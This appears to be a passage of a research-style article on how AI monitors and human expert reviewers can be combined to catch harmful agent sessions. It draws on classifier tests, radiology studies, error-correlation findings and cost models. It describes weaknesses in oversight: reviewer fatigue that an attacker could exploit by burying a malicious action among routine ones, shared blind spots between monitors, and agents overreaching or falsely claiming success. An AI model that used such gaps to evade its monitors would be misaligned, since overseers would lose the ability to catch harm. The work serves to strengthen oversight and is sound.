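Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. The choice of commands may have suited the classifier, which Anthropic built to block irreversible and destructive actions. The 89% figure applies to commands that are plainly dangerous. Ji and colleagues found that the same classifier missed 81% of dangerous actions when the limits of the user's permission were unclear.

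The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and they may not have known which files mattered. Someone protecting a real project would probably look harder. But the testers knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

They were also trying to finish a coding task, and the prompts interrupted it, whereas the invented company's experts read a session from start to finish solely to find harm. A low score from people who were busy coding is therefore weak evidence about how well expert reviewers find harm.

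Anthropic gives no false-alarm figures for this test, so the comparison covers only missed detections. A tester who refused every command would have scored 100%. Other figures suggest the classifier did not outscore the testers simply by refusing more. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of real actions in the March evaluation, while users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of permission prompts. But those figures come from different people and different actions, and some of the users' refusals were presumably correct.

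Data from real use points in the same direction. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve each step themselves.

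In the same announcement, Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This is compatible with the test if people review such changes more carefully than they answer routine prompts. Some evidence suggests they do. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, although many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than danger. The test supports replacing routine prompts with the classifier, but it doesn't measure what an engineer would miss when checking one important change.

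### Why people miss rare cases

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when a target was present 50% of the time, 16% when it was present 10% of the time, and 30% when it was present 1% of the time, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites later laboratory studies in which untrained people missed 40% or more of targets at a prevalence of 10% or below.

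Experts, too, can miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Each added case went to a single radiologist. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half of the cases had cancer.

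The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs of cancer were visible in the images. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although chance could account for that difference.

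The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answer. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. They also explain that an experiment that varied only prevalence would be impractical, because radiologists would immediately notice if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal images.

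The usual explanation is that people change their threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, describes two thresholds that may be involved: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. This moves them down and to the left on an ROC curve, while a monitor's threshold stays where its operator set it.

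In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the shift appeared only when people learned after each item whether they had been right. But *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a paper on spotting abnormal blood cells, notes that it also occurs without feedback if people already know that targets are rare. The invented company's experts would know from experience that targets are rare.

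Suppose the company measured its experts' 90% detection rate on a test set in which half the sessions were harmful. If their miss rate rose on the job by the same factor as the radiologists', it would go from 10% to 25%. The experts would then catch 150 of the 200 harmful sessions a month, as many as the monitor. Reading an agent's record is a different task from reading an X-ray, so the real change could be smaller or larger, but it could be enough to reverse the company's decision.

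Making the experts aware of the problem may not solve it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in the laboratory, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Detection rose only when they inserted short runs in which targets were common and people received feedback, and this also raised false alarms.

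### Fatigue and habit

Rarity affects reviewers from the first session of the day, but their attention can also fade as the day goes on. In classic experiments on vigilance, the ability to sustain attention, people wait for a brief signal and miss it if their attention lapses at that moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening differs because the image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An agent's record also stays available, so the company can't simply apply miss rates from those experiments to its reviewers.

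Attention still matters when people can take their time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

A company might address this differently from a raised threshold. Reviewers who have raised their threshold miss more but also raise fewer false alarms, and their manager could ask them to flag more readily. If their attention has drifted instead, they miss more without reducing false alarms, and shorter shifts might help more than new instructions. Either could explain the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. Comparing how often they refused harmless commands early and late in the session would help to show which.

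People who answer the same kind of prompt over and over may also stop reading it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners decide permission requests, cites research that found this habituation with security warnings. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. If manual approval caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the other three-quarters of sessions and none in the bypassed ones, it would catch only about 10% overall.

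Casual approvers do better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide whether to approve each action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones and 6% of the required ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

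That is a much higher detection rate than in Anthropic's test, but more than a third of the actions were overreaching, and each prompt described the action in plain language. The rate also varied widely by action, with only 21% of participants letting the agent post publicly that the user was travelling and 88% letting it call the airport to confirm a flight. Some of those who allowed the call may have been happy for the agent to make it, in which case the study counted a deliberate choice as a miss.

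Another 44 people in Yan's study saw only the ten actions that a model had passed to them, including all seven overreaching ones. They had fewer prompts to answer, and a much larger share of those prompts were for overreaching actions. They still blocked only 54% of the overreaching actions, so fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful.

### Developers who check an agent's work

Many organisations depend on people to catch agents' mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

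In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well such checking works on a task closer to expert review than approving commands is. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it contained a defect that the checks did not reveal. The participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

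Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't estimate its reviewers' miss rate by asking them how sure they are.

A measure of what reviewers miss can't rely on how much checking they do, either. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required checks. In 23 of those, they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 40, they looked into risks specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 and fixed the code in 26. Two more fixes came from reading and editing the code directly.

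Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the advanced group had only seven people. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. The study didn't assign them different amounts of time, so it can't show that longer reviews would have caught more. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another, so a reviewer's miss rate, like a monitor's, depends on the mix of cases.

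The order of tasks may also affect how many defects reviewers catch in a test. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the rise, but people who have just learned that they missed something are likely to look harder. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the effect may not be real. If it is, reviewers relax quickly once an agent's work looks good again, and a test full of obvious failures would overstate how alert they are on the job.

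Experienced developers describe similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched agents at work, and mostly skimmed the logs when they did. They did most of their checking afterwards, when they reviewed the finished code. One reported reading and approving "every single line", while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, an inference that the silent defects were designed to defeat. These are the developers' own accounts of how they check code, so they don't measure how much the developers miss.

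### Careful experts and casual approvers

The studies differ most in what participants had to do. In the table, "harmful" includes cancers and defects, and for the programming study, "caught" means fixed.

| Study | People and task | Share of items harmful | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | 14 breast radiologists reading scans at work | About 1% | 70% | 20% |
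| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 6 of the same radiologists in a test session | 50% | 88% | 27% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people checking an agent's code for silent defects | 33% | 39% | Not reported |
| Yan | 34 people approving everyday actions | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers approving commands | One command per session | 14% | Not reported |

Only the radiologists were trained specialists whose job was to find the harm. Their results suggest that experts who read carefully can catch most of it but still miss far more at work than in a test. The other three studies show that people can miss a lot when they approve an agent's actions or check its code while trying to finish something else. None of the four studies tested trained reviewers reading whole agent sessions for harm, so they can't confirm or refute the invented company's 90%.

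The company can measure how often its experts miss harmful sessions by copying the method Evans and colleagues used in the clinic, which they suggest could become a routine audit. The company stages 200 harmful sessions, adds them to the experts' ordinary queue a few at a time, and runs the monitor on the same sessions. The experts' reading costs $5,000, on top of the $20,000 for staging. Staff should learn that a session was staged only when they try to report it, as the radiologists did, so nobody starts a real investigation. If the experts miss 20 of the 200, their true miss rate on similar sessions is probably between 7% and 15%.

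The difficulty is keeping harmful sessions rare during the test. If a team reads all 100,000 sessions each month, adding 50 staged harmful ones a month would raise prevalence only from 0.2% to 0.25%, and the test would finish in four months. A team that reads 2,000 sessions a month would normally see about four harmful ones. Adding four staged ones a month would double the prevalence, and the test would still take more than four years. If the company accepted a prevalence of 1%, as Evans and colleagues did, the smaller team could add 16 a month and finish in about a year.

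A quick test with many harmful sessions is still worth running first, as long as the company treats the experts' score as a likely upper limit. If experts with plenty of time catch no more than the monitor when half the sessions are harmful, they are unlikely to catch more than it does on the job.

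## Ways of combining the monitor and the experts

The company can divide the work between the monitor and the experts. Experts can check the monitor's flags, read a sample of sessions, or read only the sessions where a mistake would do the most damage. Each complete way of dividing the work is an arrangement. What an arrangement catches depends on how good the monitor and the experts are and on which sessions each of them reads.

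### Coverage

Coverage is the share of all sessions that a reader looks at. If the reader picks them at random, then

detections = harmful sessions × coverage × sensitivity

If experts read a random 5% of the month's sessions, they read 5,000, of which about 10 are harmful. They catch 200 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 9 harmful sessions. The weaker monitor reads every session and catches 200 × 1 × 0.75 = 150. The experts would have to read 83% of all sessions to match it.

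Monitors can have gaps in coverage too. In Claude Code, most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic exempts tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, and users can exempt others. In a test by Ji and colleagues, even a perfect classifier would have caught only about 63% of the dangerous actions, because the rest were not sent to it.

If experts don't choose sessions at random, the share of all harmful sessions that are in their selection replaces coverage in the formula. Suppose that in 5,000 of the company's sessions the agent has production access, meaning it can change the live systems customers use, and that these include 60 of the 200 harmful sessions. Experts who read those 5,000 sessions see 30% of all harmful sessions and catch 54, compared with 5% and 9 if they read 5,000 sessions chosen at random.

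### Requiring both flags or accepting either

When the monitor and an expert read the same session, the company needs a rule for disagreements. Under a series rule, a session counts as flagged only if both flag it. Under a parallel rule, one flag is enough. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2024), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the effects of applying each rule to a pair of medical tests. They assume that the tests err independently, so that among patients who have the disease, a miss by one test doesn't change the probability that the other will miss too.

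Call the two sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and the two false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂. In series, both readers have to catch a harmful session, and a false alarm survives only if both raise it:

sensitivity = s₁ × s₂

false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

In parallel, a harmful session slips through only if both readers miss it, and a harmless one escapes a flag only if both leave it alone:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

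false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

For the company's monitor and experts, the series rule gives 135 detections (67.5% sensitivity) and 20 false alarms (a 0.02% rate). The parallel rule gives 195 detections (97.5%) and 2,974 false alarms (2.98%). A series rule can never catch more than the less sensitive reader would alone, and a parallel rule always raises at least as many false alarms as either reader does alone. Anthropic's two-stage classifier follows the series pattern, since its second stage reduced false alarms but added misses.

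Böttcher and colleagues point out that under a series rule the second reader needs to read only what the first reader flagged, and under a parallel rule only what the first reader did not flag. If the monitor goes first, the company's experts would read 1,148 sessions under the series rule and 98,852 under the parallel rule. Applying the parallel rule to every session therefore takes almost as much expert time as having no monitor.

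A monitor used in series with experts should usually flag more readily than one that works alone, because experts will remove most of its false alarms but can't recover what it misses. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the vendor's monitor from the earlier example catches 190 harmful sessions but raises 9,980 false alarms, too many for staff to investigate. If experts read the 10,170 sessions it flags, 171 detections and 200 false alarms remain. Experts would catch only slightly more, 180, by reading all 100,000 sessions. The company's present monitor does better alone at a 1% false-alarm rate, but in series it yields only 135 detections.

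*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of such a lenient first stage, using mammograms from Stockholm. The AI system's threshold was set so that it would clear half of the healthy cases without a radiologist. The radiologists' sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 percentage points in any of four breast-density groups, while specificity rose by four to seven points. The calculation used past decisions and assumed that radiologists would judge the remaining cases as before. Mastrianni and colleagues consider that unlikely, since people change their thresholds when disease becomes more common among the cases they read.

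### Six arrangements

If the monitor and the experts err independently, the company's main options give these results for a month.

| Arrangement | Expert readings | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 0 | 150 | 998 |
| Experts confirm each of the monitor's flags | 1,148 | 135 | 20 |
| Experts read a random 5%, no monitor | 5,000 | 9 | 100 |
| Targeted review | 5,000 | 163.5 | 1,096 |
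| Experts read everything, no monitor | 100,000 | 180 | 1,996 |
| Both read everything, either flag counts | 100,000 | 195 | 2,974 |

In targeted review, the monitor reads every session and experts also read the 5,000 with production access. The monitor works alone on the remaining sessions and catches 75% of the 140 harmful ones, or 105. In sessions with production access, a flag from either the monitor or an expert counts, and together they catch 97.5% of the 60 harmful ones, or 58.5. This count is fractional because it is an average over many months. The false alarms are 1% of the 94,860 harmless sessions without production access plus 2.98% of the 4,940 harmless sessions with it.

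The experts add 13.5 detections to the monitor's 150 this way. If they instead read 5,000 random sessions, they would add only about two, because about 10 of those sessions would be harmful and the monitor already catches most of them.

Having experts confirm each flag removes 978 false alarms but loses 15 of the monitor's detections. The company can end up with this arrangement unintentionally, because someone has to investigate every flag. If investigators only reread the session record, they are acting as a second review stage and will dismiss some real harm. Using the monitor alone keeps its 150 detections only if investigators have better evidence than the record.

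The table also assumes that experts catch 90% of the harmful sessions they read, however common those sessions are. Harmful sessions make up 0.2% of a random sample, 1.2% of the sessions with production access and 13% of the monitor's flags. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed far fewer cancers when cancers were common, so the experts might do better on flagged sessions than on a random sample.

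*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements on the same 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram separately. Any one of them could send the case to a conference of radiologists (a parallel rule), and the conference decided whether to recall the woman for more tests (a series check).

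| Readers | Cancers found | Cases sent to the conference |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (average) | 88 | 887 |
| AI alone | 102 | 1,223 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 |
| One radiologist and AI | About 111 | 1,848 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 |

Two radiologists and the AI together found 10 more cancers than the two radiologists alone, and sent 861 more cases to the conference. The 115 cancers in the last row are all the cancers that the study found, so the full set of readers had to score 100%. That total excludes any cancers that all three readers missed. It also excludes any that the conference dismissed, because Lehnen and colleagues counted those cases as negative.

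A total also doesn't show which cases each reader finds. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI's 13 misses included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. For the company, one missed session that damages the production database may matter more than several that spoil a test file, but each counts as one miss.

### When both miss the same sessions

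The 195 in the table assumes that the monitor's and the experts' errors are independent, but readers often find the same cases hard. How many cases the two catch together depends on how much their misses overlap, as well as on their sensitivities. If the monitor's 150 detections are all among the experts' 180, having both read everything catches 180, and the monitor adds nothing. If the monitor catches all 20 cases the experts miss, the two together catch 200.

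Experts who confirm the monitor's flags would keep between 130 and 150 detections, with the number rising as more of their misses overlap with the monitor's. Targeted review could catch between 159 and 165, depending on the same overlap, if both the experts and the monitor have their usual sensitivity on sessions with production access. Confirming flags removes fewer false alarms when the experts and the monitor wrongly flag the same harmless sessions, and it could leave all 998 in place.

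In practice, AI systems and human readers tend to miss the same cases. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system on mammograms from 454 women who had developed a second cancer in the other breast. The AI detected 271 of the cancers, radiologists had detected 243 from the mammograms, and both missed 145. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 85, and the radiologists would have detected about 98 of the cancers the AI missed, instead of 38.

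Doctors found the 145 cancers by other means, such as ultrasound or MRI. Some of those cancers may not have shown on the mammogram, in which case a second reader of the same image could not have found them. Similarly, a second reviewer of an agent session cannot see actions that the record leaves out.

The German study found an overlap fairly close to what independence predicts, but its count leaves out the cancers that all three readers missed, which are the ones that would reveal a shared blind spot. The average radiologist missed 27 of the 115 cancers and the AI missed 13, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed about three of the same cancers. The study found four or five. The company would make the same mistake of leaving out shared misses if it measured overlap only on harmful sessions that the monitor or the experts had found, a problem that staged sessions avoid.

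Mastrianni and colleagues report correlations between AI scores and radiologists' assessments for two sets of mammograms. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.67 for cancers, but only 0.09 and 0.07 for healthy cases. The AI and the radiologists therefore agreed much more about which cancers looked suspicious than about which healthy images did. As a result, a series rule loses fewer cancers than independence predicts and still removes most false alarms. In the American set, with the AI at a strict setting, a series rule caught 62% of cancers, while multiplying the sensitivities predicts 55%. A parallel rule gains less than expected for the same reason. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) finds that assuming independence overstated the sensitivity of the parallel rule in an analysis of two ultrasound markers.

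People and AI still miss some different things. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examines 26 breast cancers that either the AI or human readers caught and the other missed. The median size was 9 mm for cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those people missed, so the AI was not simply a weaker version of a human reader. In agent monitoring, though, adding Anthropic's 1,053 testers to the classifier would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

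Two language models may share more errors than a model and a person do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between people.

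Asking several models to vote does not remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but was often outvoted. These results come from exam questions rather than agent sessions, so the company cannot use them to estimate how often two monitors would make the same errors. They do make it risky to assume that a second monitor from another provider will have independent errors.

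### Ten chances to catch one agent

A monitor gets several chances to catch an agent that keeps doing harm, so even a mediocre monitor could be nearly certain to catch it at least once. If the company's monitor misses each harmful session with a probability of 25%, independently of the others, the chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million.

However, the ten sessions are likely to resemble one another. Suppose agents do harm by many different methods, and each agent sticks to one. If the monitor always catches three-quarters of the methods and never catches the rest, its sensitivity is still 75%, but it has a 25% chance of missing all ten sessions. In a less extreme case, the monitor misses 95% of sessions for one-fifth of the methods and 7.5% for the others. Its sensitivity is also 75%, and it would miss all ten sessions about 12% of the time.

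The company's two-by-two table is the same in all three cases. Staff could tell them apart by staging several versions of each kind of harm and checking whether the misses are concentrated in certain kinds. If the monitor misses nine out of ten versions of one kind and none of another, more sessions of the first kind will add little protection.

Running the same monitor repeatedly on one session has the same weakness. When n estimates have an average correlation of r with one another, averaging them reduces random error only as much as this number of independent estimates would:

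n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of repeated answers from one model. Thirty answers were therefore worth only 1.1 independent ones. The task was to estimate quantities, so the correlation may differ for monitoring, but a model that misreads a session once will probably misread it again.

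Random expert review is less vulnerable to this problem, because each session has an independent chance of being read. If experts read a random 5% of sessions and catch 90% of the harm they see, they have a 4.5% chance of catching any one harmful session. If the same agent produces ten harmful sessions, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.955¹⁰, or 37%. With 50 harmful sessions, it is 90%. Experts who catch only nine harmful sessions a month through random review can still find a repeated kind of harm that the monitor never flags, provided that they can recognise it.

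### Choosing what the experts read

Targeted review selects sessions using a risk factor the company knows before the agent starts work. The company could instead have experts read the 5,000 unflagged sessions with the highest monitor scores. Which method catches more depends on how well scores below the threshold predict which sessions contain problems.

If the monitor's scores are unrelated to its misses, those 5,000 sessions contain two or three of its 50 misses, and the experts would add about two detections. If the sessions contain 40 of the misses, as in the earlier sampling example, the experts would add 36, compared with 13.5 from targeted review. The company can check how well the scores predict misses by having experts read a few hundred high-scoring and low-scoring sessions before it commits to either method. METR's monitors seldom gave scores between the extremes, which favours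 selection by risk. Selecting sessions with production access also has an advantage that the count of detections doesn't reflect, because harm in those sessions is likely to be more serious.

Breast screening offers the most evidence on selection by score. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screens. When an AI's score decided how many radiologists, if any, read each image, programmes found about as many cancers as when two radiologists read each image, while recalling 11% fewer women and needing 44% to 70% fewer initial readings. When the AI replaced one of the two radiologists, detection was also similar, but the effect on recalls varied between studies. Another person usually reviewed disagreements between the AI and the remaining radiologist, which offset some of the work saved. Most of the studies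 were simulations on past images, which the radiologists had read without knowing that an AI would be involved.

Selection by score also requires a detector that ranks sessions well, and a large language model is not always the best one. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a small detector found 72% of false successes in customer-service records at a 10% flag rate, while the strongest language-model judge found 13%. At a 20% flag rate, the detector found 89% and the judge 25%. The detector looks only at which words and word pairs a record contains, and it learned from labelled examples which ones accompany false success. The judges tended to accept an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it had finished the task. Giving them the full task specification did not help.

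The detector and the judge were tested on different samples. The reported results imply that about 7% of the detector's records were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. When nearly half the records are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of records can catch only about a fifth of the false successes. Adjusting the judge's results to a 7% prevalence raises its detection rate at that flag rate to about 16%, still far below the detector's. The adjustment has a larger effect on the share of flags that are correct. The paper reports 58% for the judge and 50% for the detector, but at 7% prevalence only about one in nine of the judge's flags would be correct.

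The detector needs training examples from the setting where it will be used. Its AUC was 0.83 on new tasks in familiar settings, but fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new setting, a similar detector's AUC recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. The detector and the judge caught some different cases, but combining their scores raised the AUC only from 0.834 to 0.855. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

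The company could use such a detector to choose which sessions its experts read, since it takes about a millisecond per record. The company would first need enough confirmed harmful sessions to train the detector. A detector trained on past incidents will rank similar ones highly but may rank a new kind of harm near the bottom, so it is still worthwhile for the experts to read some sessions chosen at random.

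### When sending more to reviewers catches less

All the arithmetic so far assumes that experts do as well on their last session of the day as on their first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if they don't. A monitor scores an agent's actions and escalates the riskier ones to a person for approval. The person catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

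chance of catching = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C))

Escalating too few actions lets dangerous ones through without review, but escalating too many tires the reviewer. In the model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases, and found the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

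| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same effect by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. If the reviewer's capacity is 25 and the monitor escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews before the malicious one arrives. By then the reviewer has a 40% chance of approving it. A monitor that escalates 26% produces only 13 reviews, and the reviewer still catches the malicious action. This comparison assumes that the monitor escalates the malicious action at both settings. In practice, a monitor that escalates less would let some malicious actions through without review.

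These results come from a model, and Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. The best escalation rates also depend on a weak monitor and on one person's labels for the 125 actions. Detection fell over a session among Anthropic's testers, which is consistent with fatigue but does not establish that fatigue was the cause.

The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer reads the actions. In this model, a review can weaken only later reviews. If the reviewer read the highest-scoring actions first, escalating more would add lower-scoring ones to the end of the queue and could not reduce what the reviewer had already caught. An approver who has to answer while the agent waits cannot sort the queue this way. The company's experts read finished sessions, so they can start with the riskiest and stop when their attention fades. Staged sessions placed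 early and late in the day would show when that happens.

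## Counting the full cost and the cost per detection

Reading a session costs the invented company $0.05 with the monitor and $25 with an expert. Running an arrangement also involves other costs, some of which can exceed the monitor's reading bill of $5,000 a month.

| Cost | What the company pays for | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Compute or licence | Running the monitor | Number and length of sessions |
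| Integration | Connecting the monitor to the agent's records and to an alert system | Mainly a one-off cost |
| Expert time | Reading sessions | Number of sessions experts read |
| False alarms | Investigating flags on harmless sessions | Number of false alarms |
| Delay | Agents standing idle, or harm continuing until someone acts | Length of the queue |
| Upkeep | Adjusting thresholds and instructions, training new reviewers | Changes in agents and staff |
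| Checking for misses | Staged sessions, random samples, adjudication | Frequency of the checks |

Testing for missed detections is easy to leave out of a budget because the monitor runs just as well without it. Under the earlier assumptions, staging 200 harmful sessions costs $20,000, so testing once a quarter adds about $6,700 a month, which is more than the monitor's reading costs.

The effect of delay depends on when sessions are read. An agent that needs approval before each risky step waits until someone answers. The company's readers review finished sessions, so no agent waits for them, but a leaked password keeps working until someone acts on the flag.

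### Fixed costs and costs per session

Some of these costs are the same however many sessions the agent runs. If F is the fixed cost per month, v the cost per session and n the number of sessions, then

monthly cost = F + v × n

Suppose integration, upkeep and testing take $20,000 of staff time a month (an assumed figure). Over 100,000 sessions, that adds $0.20 per session, four times the $0.05 cost of having the monitor read it. Over 1,000 sessions, it adds $20 per session. If experts have no fixed costs, the monitor is cheaper than having them read everything only when 20,000 + 0.05n is less than 25n, where n is the number of sessions a month. That happens above about 800 sessions. A company with fewer sessions would pay less for expert review and, on the example's figures, would also catch more.

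Experts do have fixed costs, though. At 30 sessions a day and 20 working days a month, reading all 100,000 sessions would take about 167 full-time reviewers, whom the company would have to recruit, train and manage.

### Whose costs count

*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) compares the costs of two breast screening programmes, and the result depends on which costs are counted. The model followed 1,000 hypothetical women through screening every two years from age 40 to 74. In the conventional programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the alternative, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those scoring 8 or more, about 30% of them.

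The AI system saved 11,810 human readings, worth €20,703, but its licence cost €20,840. A radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads 29 examinations in that time, or about €2.70 per examination. Dropping the second reading for 70% of examinations therefore saves an average of about €1.89 per examination, almost the same as the licence fee of €1.90. After small differences in other items are included, screening cost €552 more with the AI system than without it.

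Once Lyth and colleagues included the cost of treating cancer, the programme with AI was €59,320 cheaper. They assumed that screening found cancer 0.61% of the time with AI and 0.51% without it, so fewer cancers were diagnosed between screenings, when they tend to be more advanced and more expensive to treat. Those rates come from a Swedish trial designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than double reading. If the AI system found no extra cancers, the treatment saving would disappear and the small extra cost of screening would remain.

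The price of expert time matters too. Lyth and colleagues report that an outside company charges €4.80 per reading. If both programmes paid that price, the readings saved would be worth about €36,500, well above the cost of the licence.

The analysis includes only costs to the health service, so it leaves out costs to the women screened, such as time off work. Its list of unit costs also has no separate entry for installing the AI system or checking what it misses. A company that counted only its own spending on agent review would similarly leave out the losses of customers whose data an agent leaked.

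### What a reading costs

In the Swedish model, the AI licence costs about 70% as much as a human reading, but language models that read short pieces of text or code cost far less than people. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested such models at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where a program scans new code and warns of possible bugs. Most of the warnings are false, so the models had to pick out the real ones from a test set of 105 real bugs and 328 false warnings.

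Checking a warning with a model cost between $0.0011 and $0.12 and took between 2 and 110 seconds. The five developers and reviewers whom Du and colleagues interviewed estimated that a manual check takes about ten minutes. A second person rechecks any warning that the first reviewer calls false, which brings the total to about 20 minutes. The invented company pays $100 an hour for expert time ($25 for 15 minutes), so 20 minutes costs about $33.

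The methods in this price range differ widely in quality. The cheapest check dismissed 41% of the real bugs. One of the best methods, which combines a language model with conventional program analysis, dismissed 12% and cost $0.12 when it used Claude Opus 4. With DeepSeek-R1, it dismissed 14% and cost $0.0025. The Claude version therefore kept about two more of the 105 real bugs, at almost 50 times the price.

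Du and colleagues consider some manual review still necessary because, they report, companies expect a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs. The models' written explanations shortened a manual check from about ten minutes to three. For 1,000 warnings, a single round of checks would take 50 hours instead of 167. Those hours would cost $5,000 at the invented company's rate and the model no more than about $120, so nearly all the money would still go on people.

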